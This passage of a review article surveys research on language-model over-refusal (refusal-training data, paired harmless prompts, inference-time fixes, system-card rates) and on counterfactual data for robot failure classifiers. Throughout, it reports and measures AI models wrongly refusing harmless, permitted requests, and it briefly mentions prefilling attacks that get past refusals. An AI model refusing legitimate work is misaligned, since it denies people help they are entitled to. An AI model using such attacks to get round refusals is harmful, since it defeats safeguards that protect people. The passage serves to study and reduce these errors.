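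The wording of refusals in the training data can make a model refuse more safe requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split typical refusals into a stock apology and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the refusals. After training on apology and explanation together, the model fully answered 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest. Training on the explanation alone raised this to 71%, and explanations that named the harmful act raised it to 80%. In all three cases the model complied with only 2% to 6% of the harmful requests in two collections. A likely reason is that an explanation, such as that counterfeiting money is illegal, helps the model learn which part of a request was the problem, while the apology is the same for every harmful request.

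Signs of the confusion also appear inside models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones using a model's internal activity. The classifiers were accurate on both kinds but tended to label OR-Bench's harmless prompts as harmful.

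### Removing the harm and checking the result

To make safe counterparts, Xue and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request and then rewrite the request, changing only what was necessary to remove the harm. One request asked how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. Its counterpart asked how to get documents out of an office filing cabinet "legally and securely". The researchers then submitted each counterpart to GPT-4o as an ordinary request, and if GPT-4o refused, they repeated the procedure with a different random seed.

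This check depends on GPT-4o's failure boundary. It lets through any harm that GPT-4o overlooks, and it discards harmless counterparts that GPT-4o wrongly refuses, which may be the most useful ones. The filing-cabinet example also adds reassuring words to the original. If many counterparts do this, a model could learn that "legally" makes a request safe, much as edited inference pairs taught models to rely on "not". Xue and colleagues did not test for this.

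They did test whether the harmless remains trigger refusals. Their training objective combines the loss on harmful requests with the loss on harmless ones:

L = α·L_harmful + (1 − α)·L_harmless

With α = 1, the model trains only on refusals. A version of Llama-3 refused 3.63% of the safe counterparts before this training and 100% afterwards. This increase is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse any request.

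In the more informative setting, α = 0.2, harmless examples carry most of the weight, yet the model still refused 71.37% of the safe counterparts. Xue and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the counterparts to resemble the harmful originals less and less. The model refused 70.56% of close paraphrases, 64.26% of versions that could omit one element, and 45.38% of versions that could omit any number. Refusal therefore depended partly on how much of the original's harmless content remained.

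In a further analysis of Llama 2, an older Meta model, the ordinary chat questions it wrongly refused were closer to the refusal triggers in its internal representations than the questions it answered were. This is only a correlation, but it fits the same explanation.

### 248 matched examples against 22,000 generic ones

If harmless wording triggers refusals, the best harmless training examples should contain that wording. Xue and colleagues compared training on 248 examples built from safe counterparts with training on about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. Both training sets included the same harmful requests and refusals. The table shows the results for Llama-3.

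| Test | Before refusal training | With generic examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat questions refused (Koala) | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts refused (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

Training on the matched set, which had about one-ninetieth as many examples, led to far fewer false refusals. But the resulting model also complied with nearly six times as many harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing less often overall.

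JailbreakBench helps separate the two explanations because it contains harmful and harmless requests in the same format. Subtracting the percentage of harmful requests answered from the percentage of harmless ones answered gives 0 for a model that answers both at the same rate and 100 for a model that answers every harmless request and no harmful ones. The next table shows this difference for all four of the researchers' set-ups, calculated from the published rates.

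| Model and training method | Before refusal training | With generic examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, supervised | 10 | 4 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5, supervised | 16 | 10 | 24 |
| Llama 2, supervised with prefilling | 8 | 8 | 56 |
| Llama-3, reinforcement learning | 10 | 33 | 77 |

Prefilling puts a few compliant words before each refusal in training, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. The harmful tests in that row used attacks that supply these opening words. In every row, the matched examples produced the model that best distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, so the benefit goes beyond a lower threshold. The benefit was smallest for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which still refused 75% of the harmless requests.

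A further comparison on Llama-3 suggests that keeping the counterparts close to the harmful original greatly reduces false refusals. The model refused 21.11% of the chat questions after training with the original counterparts, but 54.56% after training with versions that could omit one element of the counterpart, almost as many as with the generic examples. The looser versions did make the model somewhat more cautious with harmful requests, reducing harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench from 7.95% to 3.46%.

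Xue and colleagues say their method reduces refusals below the level before training, but most of their results contradict this. Across five collections of harmless prompts and four set-ups, the refusal rate was lower than before training in 2 of 20 comparisons, equal in 2 and higher in 16. On OR-Bench's hard subset, every model trained with matched examples still refused more than half of the harmless prompts. The result on maths problems also varies by set-up. With generic examples, the refusal rate was 95.75% in one set-up and 0% in another.

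Two features of the experiments limit what they show about commercial systems. First, the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so an evasive reply or a useless reply to a harmful request counted as an answer if it lacked such a phrase. Second, the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models were "uncensored" versions, which other developers had modified to refuse very little, so refusal training started almost from nothing. However, matched examples also helped Llama 2, which was the ordinary chat version.

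### Harmful and harmless requests within one topic

Xue and colleagues used many kinds of harmful requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied a boundary within a single topic, political persuasion. For example, a public-sector assistant may need to refuse to write propaganda about an election but answer factual questions about it.

A language model turned each harmful training prompt into two new prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for an argument that the agency's enforcement of that policy was malicious. The test set contains 1,539 pairs made from a separate set of prompts.

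Training treated the two kinds of prompt differently. On harmful prompts, the model learned to reproduce a refusal. On harmless ones, it paid a penalty for departing from its original behaviour:

L_harmless = Σ_t KL( M₀(· | s_t) ‖ M_θ(· | s_t) )

Here s_t is the text up to position t, M₀ is the original model and M_θ is the model in training. Each model gives a probability for every possible next word, and the KL divergence measures how far M_θ's probabilities have moved from M₀'s. Training on the harmless prompts therefore teaches the model where its behaviour should stay the same.

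On Qwen3-8B, another Alibaba model, adding about 5,000 harmless prompts from such pairs cut false refusals on the test pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, but correct refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model wrongly refused 443 fewer harmless prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. These rates imply that it handled both prompts correctly in at most about 67% of the pairs before the addition and at least about 84% after it.

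The effect recurred on a small version of DeepSeek-R1 in a similar comparison with checked harmless answers. False refusals fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, and correct refusals fell from 85.3% to 81.0%. But the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts hardly changed, from 18.0% to 19.2%. For Qwen3-8B, it stayed at 13.2% in the same comparison. The paired prompts reduced false refusals on political persuasion but had little effect elsewhere.

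The two prompts in each of these pairs differ much more than the minimally edited film reviews do. In both examples that López-Ávila and colleagues print, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful one is a command. If this is common, a model could tell the prompts in many pairs apart by their grammar, and the test would not reveal this because the same procedure generated the test pairs. Pairing a harmless command, such as a request to write a neutral summary, with a harmful question would be a useful check.

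The labels also depend on the deployment. Arguing that a government agency acted maliciously is ordinary political speech, and many assistants should help with it. López-Ávila and colleagues accept that their boundary is a policy choice rather than a fact about the prompts.

### What harmless answers add

The same study examines training without any harmless examples. López-Ávila and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B to write its own refusals and checked them with WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals. After one attempt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) still had no acceptable refusal. Dropping these might have removed the hardest cases, so the researchers retried with stronger instructions until only 79 were left.

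Training on this fuller set raised refusals of harmful political prompts from 9.47% to 84.75%. Unsafe answers on three general collections of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the training prompts were all about politics. But the model also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, so much of the apparent gain in safety may be indiscriminate refusal.

Longer training runs support this reading. The table gives averages over two runs of each recipe after 12 passes through the data.

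| Training data | Harmful prompts in test pairs refused | Harmless prompts in test pairs refused | XSTest safe prompts refused | Unsafe answers to general harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and the model's own answers to general prompts | 89.8% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Refusals, outside answers to general prompts, and paired harmless prompts | 87.4% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

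Most of the general safety gain over the untrained model, which gave unsafe answers 26.3% of the time, disappeared once training included harmless examples. General answers also helped much less on the test pairs than the paired prompts did. A developer who wants a low false-alarm rate both inside and outside the topic seems to need both kinds of example. The refusal sets differ between the first row and the other two, so the table does not isolate the effect of the harmless data.

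The source of the harmless answers also mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues first used answers collected by another project, then replaced them with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself and WildGuard had checked. The prompts were almost identical. Refusals on XSTest fell from 15.20% to 5.20% when training used one set of refusals and from 25.20% to 4.40% when it used another, while unsafe answers rose modestly. Training a model on its own answers may disturb its normal behaviour less than training it on someone else's. However, the new answers differed in both who wrote them and whether they had been checked, so either difference could explain the result.

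They also built 11,955 harmless prompts around alarming words, such as "shoot" in a discussion of competitive games. Training on them along with the refusals sharply reduced false refusals on XSTest. The paper gives conflicting results for unsafe answers, which fell according to its main text but rose according to a figure caption.

Most of these comparisons rest on one training run each. For three recipes, the researchers repeated the training with a second random seed, and the XSTest refusal rate differed between the two runs by up to 8 points. The fall from 15.20% to 5.20% is therefore not much larger than the differences chance can produce. The rate on the harmless half of the test pairs differed by at most 6.5 points, so the 29-point improvement from paired prompts is much less likely to be due to chance. WildGuard both filtered many of the training answers and scored the refusal tests,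 so any bias it has could affect both.

### Fixes that need no safe counterparts

Some methods intervene when the model is in use instead of changing its training data. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used an attribution method to find the words in a prompt that contributed most to a refusal, then reworded the prompt, told the model to ignore those words, or reduced their influence inside the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, rewording raised the share of safe prompts answered from 91.6% to 98.7% and the share of unsafe prompts answered from 68.5% to 70.0%. Reducing the words' influence was riskier. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised answers to safe prompts from 86.8% to 96.4% and answers to unsafe ones from 28.5% to 44.0%. All three methods increased unsafe answers on all four models tested, as one would expect if they weaken the model's response to alarming words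 without teaching it when those words signal harm.

*Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) favours contrastive decoding, which can lower the probability of refusal words such as "Sorry" while the model writes its reply. One of its arguments is that training data for over-refusal are scarce. Xue and colleagues' method weakens that argument by making such data from harmful requests a developer already has.

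Zhang and colleagues' representation intervention does retrain the model, using 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench's larger collection, but it needs no edited counterparts. Training pushes the model's internal representations of harmful text away from their original values. Each harmful example i gets a weight proportional to

e^(−cos(h_i, h_or)/T),

where h_i is its representation, h_or is the average representation of the OR-Bench prompts, cos is their cosine similarity and T controls how strongly the weights differ. Harmful examples that resemble harmless but alarming prompts therefore count for less.

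On Llama-3, this reduced refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset from 65.20% to 39.00% and the average attack success rate from 13.71% to 8.61%. Refusals also fell on FalseReject, a separate collection, so the gain is not due only to training and testing on prompts from the same source. On Qwen2.5, almost nothing changed. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded much less often, but refusals on the hard subset rose from 14.52% to 27.94%. The method can improve the trade-off between the two errors, but the result depends heavily on the model.

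### Over-refusal in current models

Developers report much lower over-refusal rates for their own models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model refused 0.04% of harmless requests about child safety, compared with 0.67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It refused 0.01% of harmless requests about disordered eating. Newer models do not always refuse less, however. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on an Anthropic card from November 2025, gives an over-refusal rate of 0.23% for Opus 4.5 and 0.05% for the earlier Sonnet 4.5. The refused prompts were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking.

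More recent cards describe the same trade-off between errors as in the experiments. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, also from September, claims that the model makes fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5.6 Sol.

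Rates well below 1% are consistent with the much higher rates on OR-Bench's hard subset, because that subset consists of prompts chosen for being difficult even for strong models, while a developer's collection may contain many easier requests. Longer conversations can also be harder than single prompts. Yuan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 sequences of 20 requests that were harmless within a stated scenario, such as translation exercises for a language learner. The model had fully or partially refused only 3.9% of their single safe prompts, but in these sequences it fully answered only about 70% of the first five requests and 56% of all 20.

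Some false alarms now come from filters separate from the model, so testing the model alone misses them. In July 2026, Anthropic described such a filter for Claude Opus 5. A probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a trained classifier, which decides whether to block them. The filter deliberately blocks some cybersecurity work that could be used for attack or defence, and verified defenders can apply for an exemption. In these cases, whether a request is permitted may depend on who is asking, so an editor could not make a safe counterpart by changing the wording.

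## Counterfactual trajectories for robots and control tasks

Trajectories are harder to edit than text requests, where an editor can change one word and leave the others alone. Each state in a trajectory follows from the one before, so changing one action alters everything after it, and the result must still be a path the robot could take. Researchers work around this by inferring forbidden paths from an expert's choices, swapping unrelated objects between recordings, or turning recorded successes into failures. The first and third methods mainly add failures, while only swapping is well suited to making safe counterparts, which an overly cautious robot needs most.

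### Cheaper paths that the expert did not take

If an expert who always takes the shortest permitted route drives the delivery robot around a hall instead of straight across it, something on the direct route must be forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this argument into an algorithm that learns, without any examples of failure, where a robot must not go. It needs safe demonstrations, the objective that the expert was minimising (such as path length), and a description of how the robot moves. For each demonstration, it samples other paths with the same start and goal that have a lower objective value and respect every known limit. To do this, it picks a random direction in the space of possible paths, moves a random distance that keeps the path within this set, and repeats from the new path.

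Each sampled path must break the unknown constraint somewhere, or the demonstration would not have been the cheapest permitted path. The program then divides the space into cells, with O(z) = 1 for an unsafe cell and O(z) = 0 for a safe one, and looks for assignments that satisfy

Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration,
Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper path.

The assignments that satisfy both conditions form the version space. Chou and colleagues counted them for a 25-cell grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstration, there are 2^25 possible assignments, or about 34 million.

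| Evidence | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrations and cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three candidates differ only in two cells, at least one of which must be unsafe. No task in this grid has a more efficient path that crosses one of these cells without the other, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't determine which candidate is correct. The delivery robot had the same problem with the wet floor and the red cart.

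A single path that outperforms the demonstration on the task objective provides little information if it crosses many unfamiliar cells. If it crosses three, it rules out only the one-eighth of candidate labelings in which all three are safe. A path that differs from the demonstration in only one cell can rule out half, because only that cell can be unsafe. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample short segments and leave the rest of the demonstration unchanged.

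They prove that even then, a learner can be certain only about a forbidden region's outer shell, which is at most as thick as the distance the robot covers in one step. Any path that goes deeper must cross the shell first, so the shell alone could always explain why the path is unsafe. Long straight walls are also hard to learn if the objective is to minimize path length, because no shorter path enters the region beside the wall at only one point.

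These limits make the learned region too small, but the method can also make it too large. In a test with a simulated car, some of the more efficient paths crossed both the real obstacle and an area that no demonstration had visited. The program marked part of that area as unsafe, although the paths were unsafe only because they crossed the obstacle. The guarantee for continuous motion does not rule this out, because it ensures only that the learned region lies within an enlarged version of the obstacle. The obstacle is enlarged by roughly the distance the car could travel during the longest sampled path, which lasted up to 14.1 seconds.

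The argument also requires a nearly optimal expert, but people driving a simulated car were not optimal. For these demonstrations, Chou and colleagues treated paths with less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The resulting map had the highest error of any in their experiments. An expert who avoids a path out of habit causes a similar problem, because the program will classify that path as forbidden.

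### The same inference with a learned model of motion

Chou and colleagues' algorithm needs a model of how the robot moves, which is difficult to obtain for a robot with many joints. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace this model with a neural network trained on the expert's recordings. Their method is called CF-KKT, where CF stands for "counterfactual" and KKT for the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, equations that the best solution to a constrained problem normally satisfies.

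The network f̂ predicts the next state from the current state and action. The program takes 24 consecutive steps from an expert recording and makes 64 variants by adding random noise to each action. On the robot tasks, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, although actions range only from −1 to 1. More than 60% of the altered values end up at one of the limits, so these variants are far from minimal edits.

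The program uses f̂ to predict where each variant leads, and does the same for the expert's own actions from the same starting state. It scores both paths with

J = Σ γ^h·r(x_h, u_h) + γ^H·V̂(x_H), for h = 0 to H − 1,

where r is the known reward for state x_h and action u_h, H is the 24 steps, and γ = 0.99 gives slightly less weight to later rewards. V̂ estimates the reward still to come after the last step. Without it, a variant could score well by collecting reward quickly and ending in a bad position. The advantage of a variant is its J minus the expert's J, and the program keeps only variants with a positive advantage.

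Lemma 1 justifies this test under ideal conditions. Assume that the expert's path is the best permitted one, the predictions are exact, and V̂ gives the best reward still obtainable without breaking the constraint. Suppose a variant scores higher than the expert but is permitted at all 24 steps. If it has a permitted continuation, following the variant and then the best such continuation would produce a permitted path that earns more than the expert's, which contradicts the first assumption. If it has no permitted continuation, V̂ is minus infinity and the variant cannot score higher. A higher-scoring variant must therefore break the constraint at one or more steps.

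A variant that scores lower than the expert may be safe or unsafe, so the lemma cannot label it and the program discards it. CF-KKT therefore creates only failures, and its evidence of safe behaviour comes from the expert.

### Training the constraint from both sides

The failure classifier in CF-KKT is a second network, ĉ, which should be positive for unsafe states and zero or negative for safe ones. For the variants that the program keeps, the training loss is

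L_CF = average of max(m − c̄, 0)²,

where c̄ is the average of ĉ over the variant's steps and m is a positive margin. The loss pushes ĉ up along the whole path, although the lemma guarantees only one unsafe step. A safe step that leads to a violation therefore tends to get a higher danger score too, much like the safe moments before a stumble in Ju and colleagues' training labels.

A second loss uses the expert's steps:

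L_KKT = average of [‖∇L̂‖² + w_p·max(ĉ, 0)² + w_c·(λ·ĉ)² + w_a·|ĉ|], with L̂ = −r + λ·ĉ + νᵀ(f̂ − x′).

Here x′ is the recorded next state, ν is a set of multipliers for the robot's motion, and λ measures how strongly the constraint holds the expert back. The gradient term is large if the expert could have earned more reward with a small change and neither the constraint nor the robot's motion explains why they didn't. The second term penalises marking an expert's step as unsafe. The third discourages a large λ away from the boundary, where the constraint should have no effect. The last term stops the network from placing every expert step deep inside the safe region, but it also pulls the boundary towards the expert's paths.

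The exact Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions connect each step with its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues tried using them, but training broke down numerically on two robot tasks and reward collapsed on the others, so they treat each step separately. The final loss is a weighted sum of L_CF and L_KKT.

To see how often the supposed failures were real, they compared the selected variants with the true constraints on five simulated robot tasks. Depending on the task, 92.2% to 100% of the paths contained a violation, and 74.9% to 100% of the individual states were violations. The 74.9% came from a task with a one-legged hopper, so about a quarter of the states on its supposedly unsafe paths were safe. Only 8% of the hopper's variants broke the constraint at the first step, compared with 72% at the last. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged runner must not go too far backwards, no variants broke the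 constraint at the first step but 83% did at the last, so one-step variants would have contained no violations.

### Better placement, but still too much caution

Zhang and colleagues first tested CF-KKT in four simulated mazes. They compared it with ICSDICE, which also learns from a second set of recordings that may contain violations, and with SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to mark unsafe areas. CF-KKT matched the true unsafe region best, with an average intersection over union of 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE.

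These scores measure where each method places the unsafe region but not how large it would make that region. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every method's threshold so that it marked exactly 15% of the grid as unsafe. A method that would mark the whole maze as unsafe at its own threshold could therefore still score well. The fixed 15% also limits the best possible score. If the true obstacle covered 10% of the grid, a perfect ranking would score only 10/15, or 0.67.

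A planner then used the learned maps to steer through the mazes. It spent 4.2% to 9.3% of its steps inside the true obstacles with CF-KKT's maps, compared with 14.0% to 20.9% with ICSDICE's. Even with the true maps, it spent up to 6.0% of its steps there because it sometimes cut across the corners of obstacles. In the Wide maze, the planner reached the goal from an average of 17.7 of 20 starting points with CF-KKT and 18.3 with ICSDICE. In Zigzag, the averages were 18.7 and 17.3. CF-KKT's extra safety in these two mazes therefore did not come from blocking most routes.

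The robot tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and each has one hidden constraint, such as a speed limit. CF-KKT led to fewer violations than ICSDICE on all five tasks. The largest reduction was 96.8%, for a four-legged "ant" with a speed limit, which had 2.8 violating steps per 1,000 instead of 87.5 but earned about a tenth less reward. The smallest was 34.6%, for HalfCheetah, which had 54.3 violating steps per 1,000 instead of 83.0. The exact percentages are uncertain because the ICSDICE results varied greatly between training runs (the standard deviation for the speed-limited ant was 117 steps).

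The phrase "without unsafe data" applies only to how CF-KKT learned its constraint. To train the robots' final behaviour, the researchers used 200,000 further recorded steps, many of them violations, after removing the ones the constraint marked as unsafe.

These further steps also provide the best available evidence on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues report what share of the steps each version of the method let through and what share was truly safe. Even if every step let through was safe, the difference between the two shares represents safe steps marked unsafe. Dividing this difference by the truly safe share gives the minimum false-alarm rate, shown in the last column.

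| Task | Truly safe | Let through, L_KKT only | Let through, full method | Lowest possible false-alarm rate, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with speed limit | 77.4% | 99.2% | 68.1% | 12% |
| Ant with joint-speed limit | 63.2% | 89.0% | 52.8% | 16% |
| Hopper | 45.3% | 58.6% | 24.1% | 47% |
| HalfCheetah | 51.2% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 30% |
| Walker with speed limit | 25.9% | 69.2% | 20.3% | 22% |

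The full method was too cautious on every task. When trained on the counterfactual failures alone, the classifier let nothing through. HalfCheetah and the walker then broke no constraints because they did almost nothing, and their average rewards were −3 and −6, compared with 2,338 and 410 for the full method.

Yet the classifier trained only on failures ranked states well. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a random unsafe state a higher danger score than a random safe one. AUC averaged 0.778 with counterfactual failures alone, 0.749 with the full method and 0.564 with L_KKT alone. The network learned from the failures which states were more dangerous than others, but it needed the expert's data to place the boundary between safe and unsafe.

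The cause of the remaining false alarms differs between tasks. On HalfCheetah, the full method's AUC was 0.993, so its false-alarm rate was probably close to the minimum of 30%, and a different threshold could remove most of the false alarms. On the hopper task, the AUC was only 0.602, so the actual false-alarm rate is probably well above 47%, and moving the threshold to reduce it would let many more dangers through.

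Part of the excess caution may come from the term that pulls the boundary towards the expert. In a simpler version of the method without the gradient term, removing this pull raised the share of steps let through on every task, including from 8.8% to 44.5% for the hopper. The ranking changed little, which suggests that the pull mainly affected the threshold.

A simpler experiment shows whether a learned constraint is too cautious or too lenient. When the form of the constraint is known and only one number is missing, Zhang and colleagues can solve the optimality conditions for that number with a single demonstration. Two robots had to stay in front of a line at −3. The method put the line at −2.98 for HalfCheetah, which is almost exact, and at −2.05 for the ant, which forbids nearly a unit of safe ground. A version of ICSDICE that was also given the form put the lines at −1.23 and −3.99,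 too cautious for HalfCheetah and too lenient for the ant.

CF-KKT also requires the expert's reward function. Replacing the true reward with a network trained to predict it raised violations on HalfCheetah from 54.3 to 133.5 steps per 1,000. Violations fell to 51.1 when the network was also trained to match the true reward's gradients with respect to state and action. This fix requires the true gradients, so it does not help when the reward is unknown.

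### Moving a cart from one recording to another

Swapping combines parts of real recordings. Suppose the red cart stood by the wall during one of the delivery robot's failures and didn't affect the robot's wheels. A program can then copy the cart's recorded position into a safe trip, which produces the missing record of a dry trip past a cart.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) explains when such a swap is valid. Its method, CoDA, describes a state as a fixed list of parts, usually one for each object. An arrow runs from one part now to another part at the next step if changing the first could directly alter the second. Over a whole task, almost every arrow exists because any two objects might collide, but at a particular moment most objects are too far apart to affect each other. Two groups of parts are independent at that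 moment if no chain of arrows, including arrows from the robot's actions, connects them.

The program takes two recorded steps and works out the arrows for each. It picks a group that is independent of everything else in both steps and copies that group's state, action and next state from one recording into the other. Then it works out the arrows for the combined step and rejects the result if the group is no longer independent. This check is needed because the swap may put two objects from different recordings in the same place, where they would collide.

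The groups must also follow the same laws of motion in both recordings. Pitis and colleagues give the example of two rooms, one of them icy. The state of the floor never changes within either room, so it may look unrelated to movement, but combining a movement from the dry room with the icy floor gives a false result. Similarly, if the program treats the water on the delivery robot's floor as an unrelated object, it can produce a recording in which the robot crosses the wet floor without slipping. This would teach the robot that the water is harmless, even though it is the real cause of slipping.

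Swapping m independent groups among n recorded steps can produce up to n^m combinations, so 1,000 steps with three groups could give a billion. The benefit was largest where data were scarce. In a simulated game of Pong, an agent trained on 25,000 real steps succeeded 13.2% of the time. Adding an equal number of swapped steps raised this to 43.8%, while adding the same number from a learned model of the game raised it only to 18.5%. With 250,000 real steps, adding swapped steps raised success from 78.2% to 85.0%, or to 87.8% with three swapped steps for each real one.

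The program learned the arrows for Pong, but in two tasks where a robot arm pushes or slides objects, Pitis and colleagues simply treated objects more than 10 centimetres apart as independent. In another task, with bouncing shapes, the agent learned faster with the true arrows than with learned ones.

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, simplify the problem by assuming that objects hardly ever affect each other. Their method, CAIAC, then only has to find out which objects the robot is affecting. For object j in state s, it estimates

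C_j(s) = E_a[ KL( P(s′_j | s, a) ‖ P(s′_j | s) ) ],

which measures how much knowing the action a changes the prediction of the object's next state s′_j. If the value is below a threshold, the program treats the object as outside the robot's influence and can swap it with the same object from another recording.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues describe a kitchen robot whose demonstrations always show the microwave open before the robot slides a cabinet open. The robot may learn that the microwave must be open, and then fail to open the cabinet when the microwave is closed. Swapping the microwave's state between recordings breaks this link. The same swap would help a failure classifier that had learned to associate an open microwave with danger by breaking that association.

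CAIAC does not repeat the independence check after a swap. The influence estimate comes from real recordings and may be unreliable for new combinations, so the researchers accept that a small fraction of the variants may be physically impossible. This may be a reasonable compromise for training a policy, but for a failure classifier, an impossible variant labeled "safe" could hide a collision.

Both methods were designed for learning how to act, and Pitis and colleagues measured task success and speed of learning, not false alarms. Using either method for a failure classifier would require an extra step, because an object can affect safety without affecting motion. A recording of a robot arm swinging a knife through empty space is safe. Swapping in a person who stands there changes neither the arm's recorded motion nor, until contact, the person's, but the swing is now dangerous. The new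 recording therefore needs a new label from a function that takes all the objects as input. To relabel recordings, Pitis and colleagues had the true reward function in the bouncing-shapes task and trained one for Pong.

CoDA can swap only independent objects, so it also supplies more examples of objects that are far apart than of objects about to interact. It could teach the delivery robot that a cart by the wall is harmless, but it is less useful for showing how closely the robot can safely pass a cart, because at that distance the two are about to affect each other.

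### Turning recorded successes into failures

Some failure classifiers detect when a robot's task has gone wrong. Most robot datasets contain mainly successes, so these detectors have few failures to learn from. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) create failure examples from successful recordings and use them to train a detector of the same name. The detector is a vision-language model that takes an instruction and images from before and after the robot's action, and predicts whether the robot succeeded. It can also check a written plan before the robot starts.

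In a simulator, the researchers alter the robot's action. The gripper may fail to close, miss the object, pick up the wrong one or leave the right one in the wrong place. Real recordings can't be replayed with a different action, and the researchers consider current image-editing models too unreliable about physics to fake the result, so they leave the real images unedited. In some variants, a language model or a simple rule rewrites the instruction so that it no longer matches the images. In others, the researchers use the image from before the action as the image from after it too, as if the robot had achieved nothing.

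Rewriting the instruction creates a closely matched pair, because the same images appear once as a success and once as a failure. As with the edited film reviews, the details that stay the same can't predict the label on their own. The new example is an unsafe counterpart, but the pair can still help prevent overbroad avoidance.

However, making every failure in the same few ways can introduce false clues, as it did with edited text. If two identical pictures always mean failure in the training data, a detector may wrongly flag a task that should leave the scene unchanged, such as checking that a drawer is closed. To see whether the failures they made were realistic, Pacaud and colleagues ran an existing robot system on 92 simulated tasks and labelled three failures from each by hand. The mix of failure types was similar to that in their simulated data. This similarity supports their choice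 of categories, but the comparison does not test individual examples for false clues.

The researchers also discard source recordings in which the target object is missing or its marked position is unreliable. Even with good recordings, a rewritten instruction can produce a false label. If a language model changes "next to the bowl" to "beside the bowl", the robot has still succeeded, so the label "failure" is wrong and would teach the detector to raise false alarms.

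They also create some new successes. Swapping the images from before and after a robot opens a drawer, and changing "open" to "close" in the instruction, gives a recording of a robot successfully closing it. This added about 20% more successes to the real-robot data. These are permitted examples, but they are made from other successes rather than by removing the cause of a failure.

The training set contains about 31,000 examples. The table shows accuracy on three collections of real-world recordings that none of the models had seen in training. The first two rows compare the Cosmos-Reason2 model before and after training on the new data.

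| Detector | RoboFail, actions | RoboFail, plans | UR5-Fail, actions | UR5-Fail, plans | RoboVQA, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2, before | 78% | 53% | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, after | 82% | 70% | 65% | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-4o, no robot-failure training | 80% | 67% | 77% | 85% | 79% |
| Guardian | 86% | 70% | 77% | 89% | 85% |

The new data improved Cosmos-Reason2 on all five tests, especially at checking plans. Guardian outperformed GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on four tests and only matched it on the fifth, which uses real action failures from UR5-Fail that people labelled. Its lead on RoboFail's plans amounts to about one example, since that test has only 30. Its results on UR5-Fail's plans may somewhat overstate its ability, because those plan errors came from the same procedure as the training errors. Pacaud and colleagues also connected Guardian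 to a robot system that replans or retries when Guardian detects a failure, and they report higher task success in simulation and on a real robot.

Accuracy combines false alarms and misses. UR5-Fail has about as many successes as failures, so an accuracy of 77% means that the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to about 46%, and the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from zero to 46%. The false-alarm rate matters more in deployment than in this balanced test, because a working robot should succeed much more often than it fails. Suppose both rates are 23% and the robot completes 900 of 1,000 steps correctly. The detector would then interrupt 207 successful steps and catch 77 of the 100 failures, so nearly three out of four alarms would be false.

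## Finding the safe cases that a classifier wrongly flags

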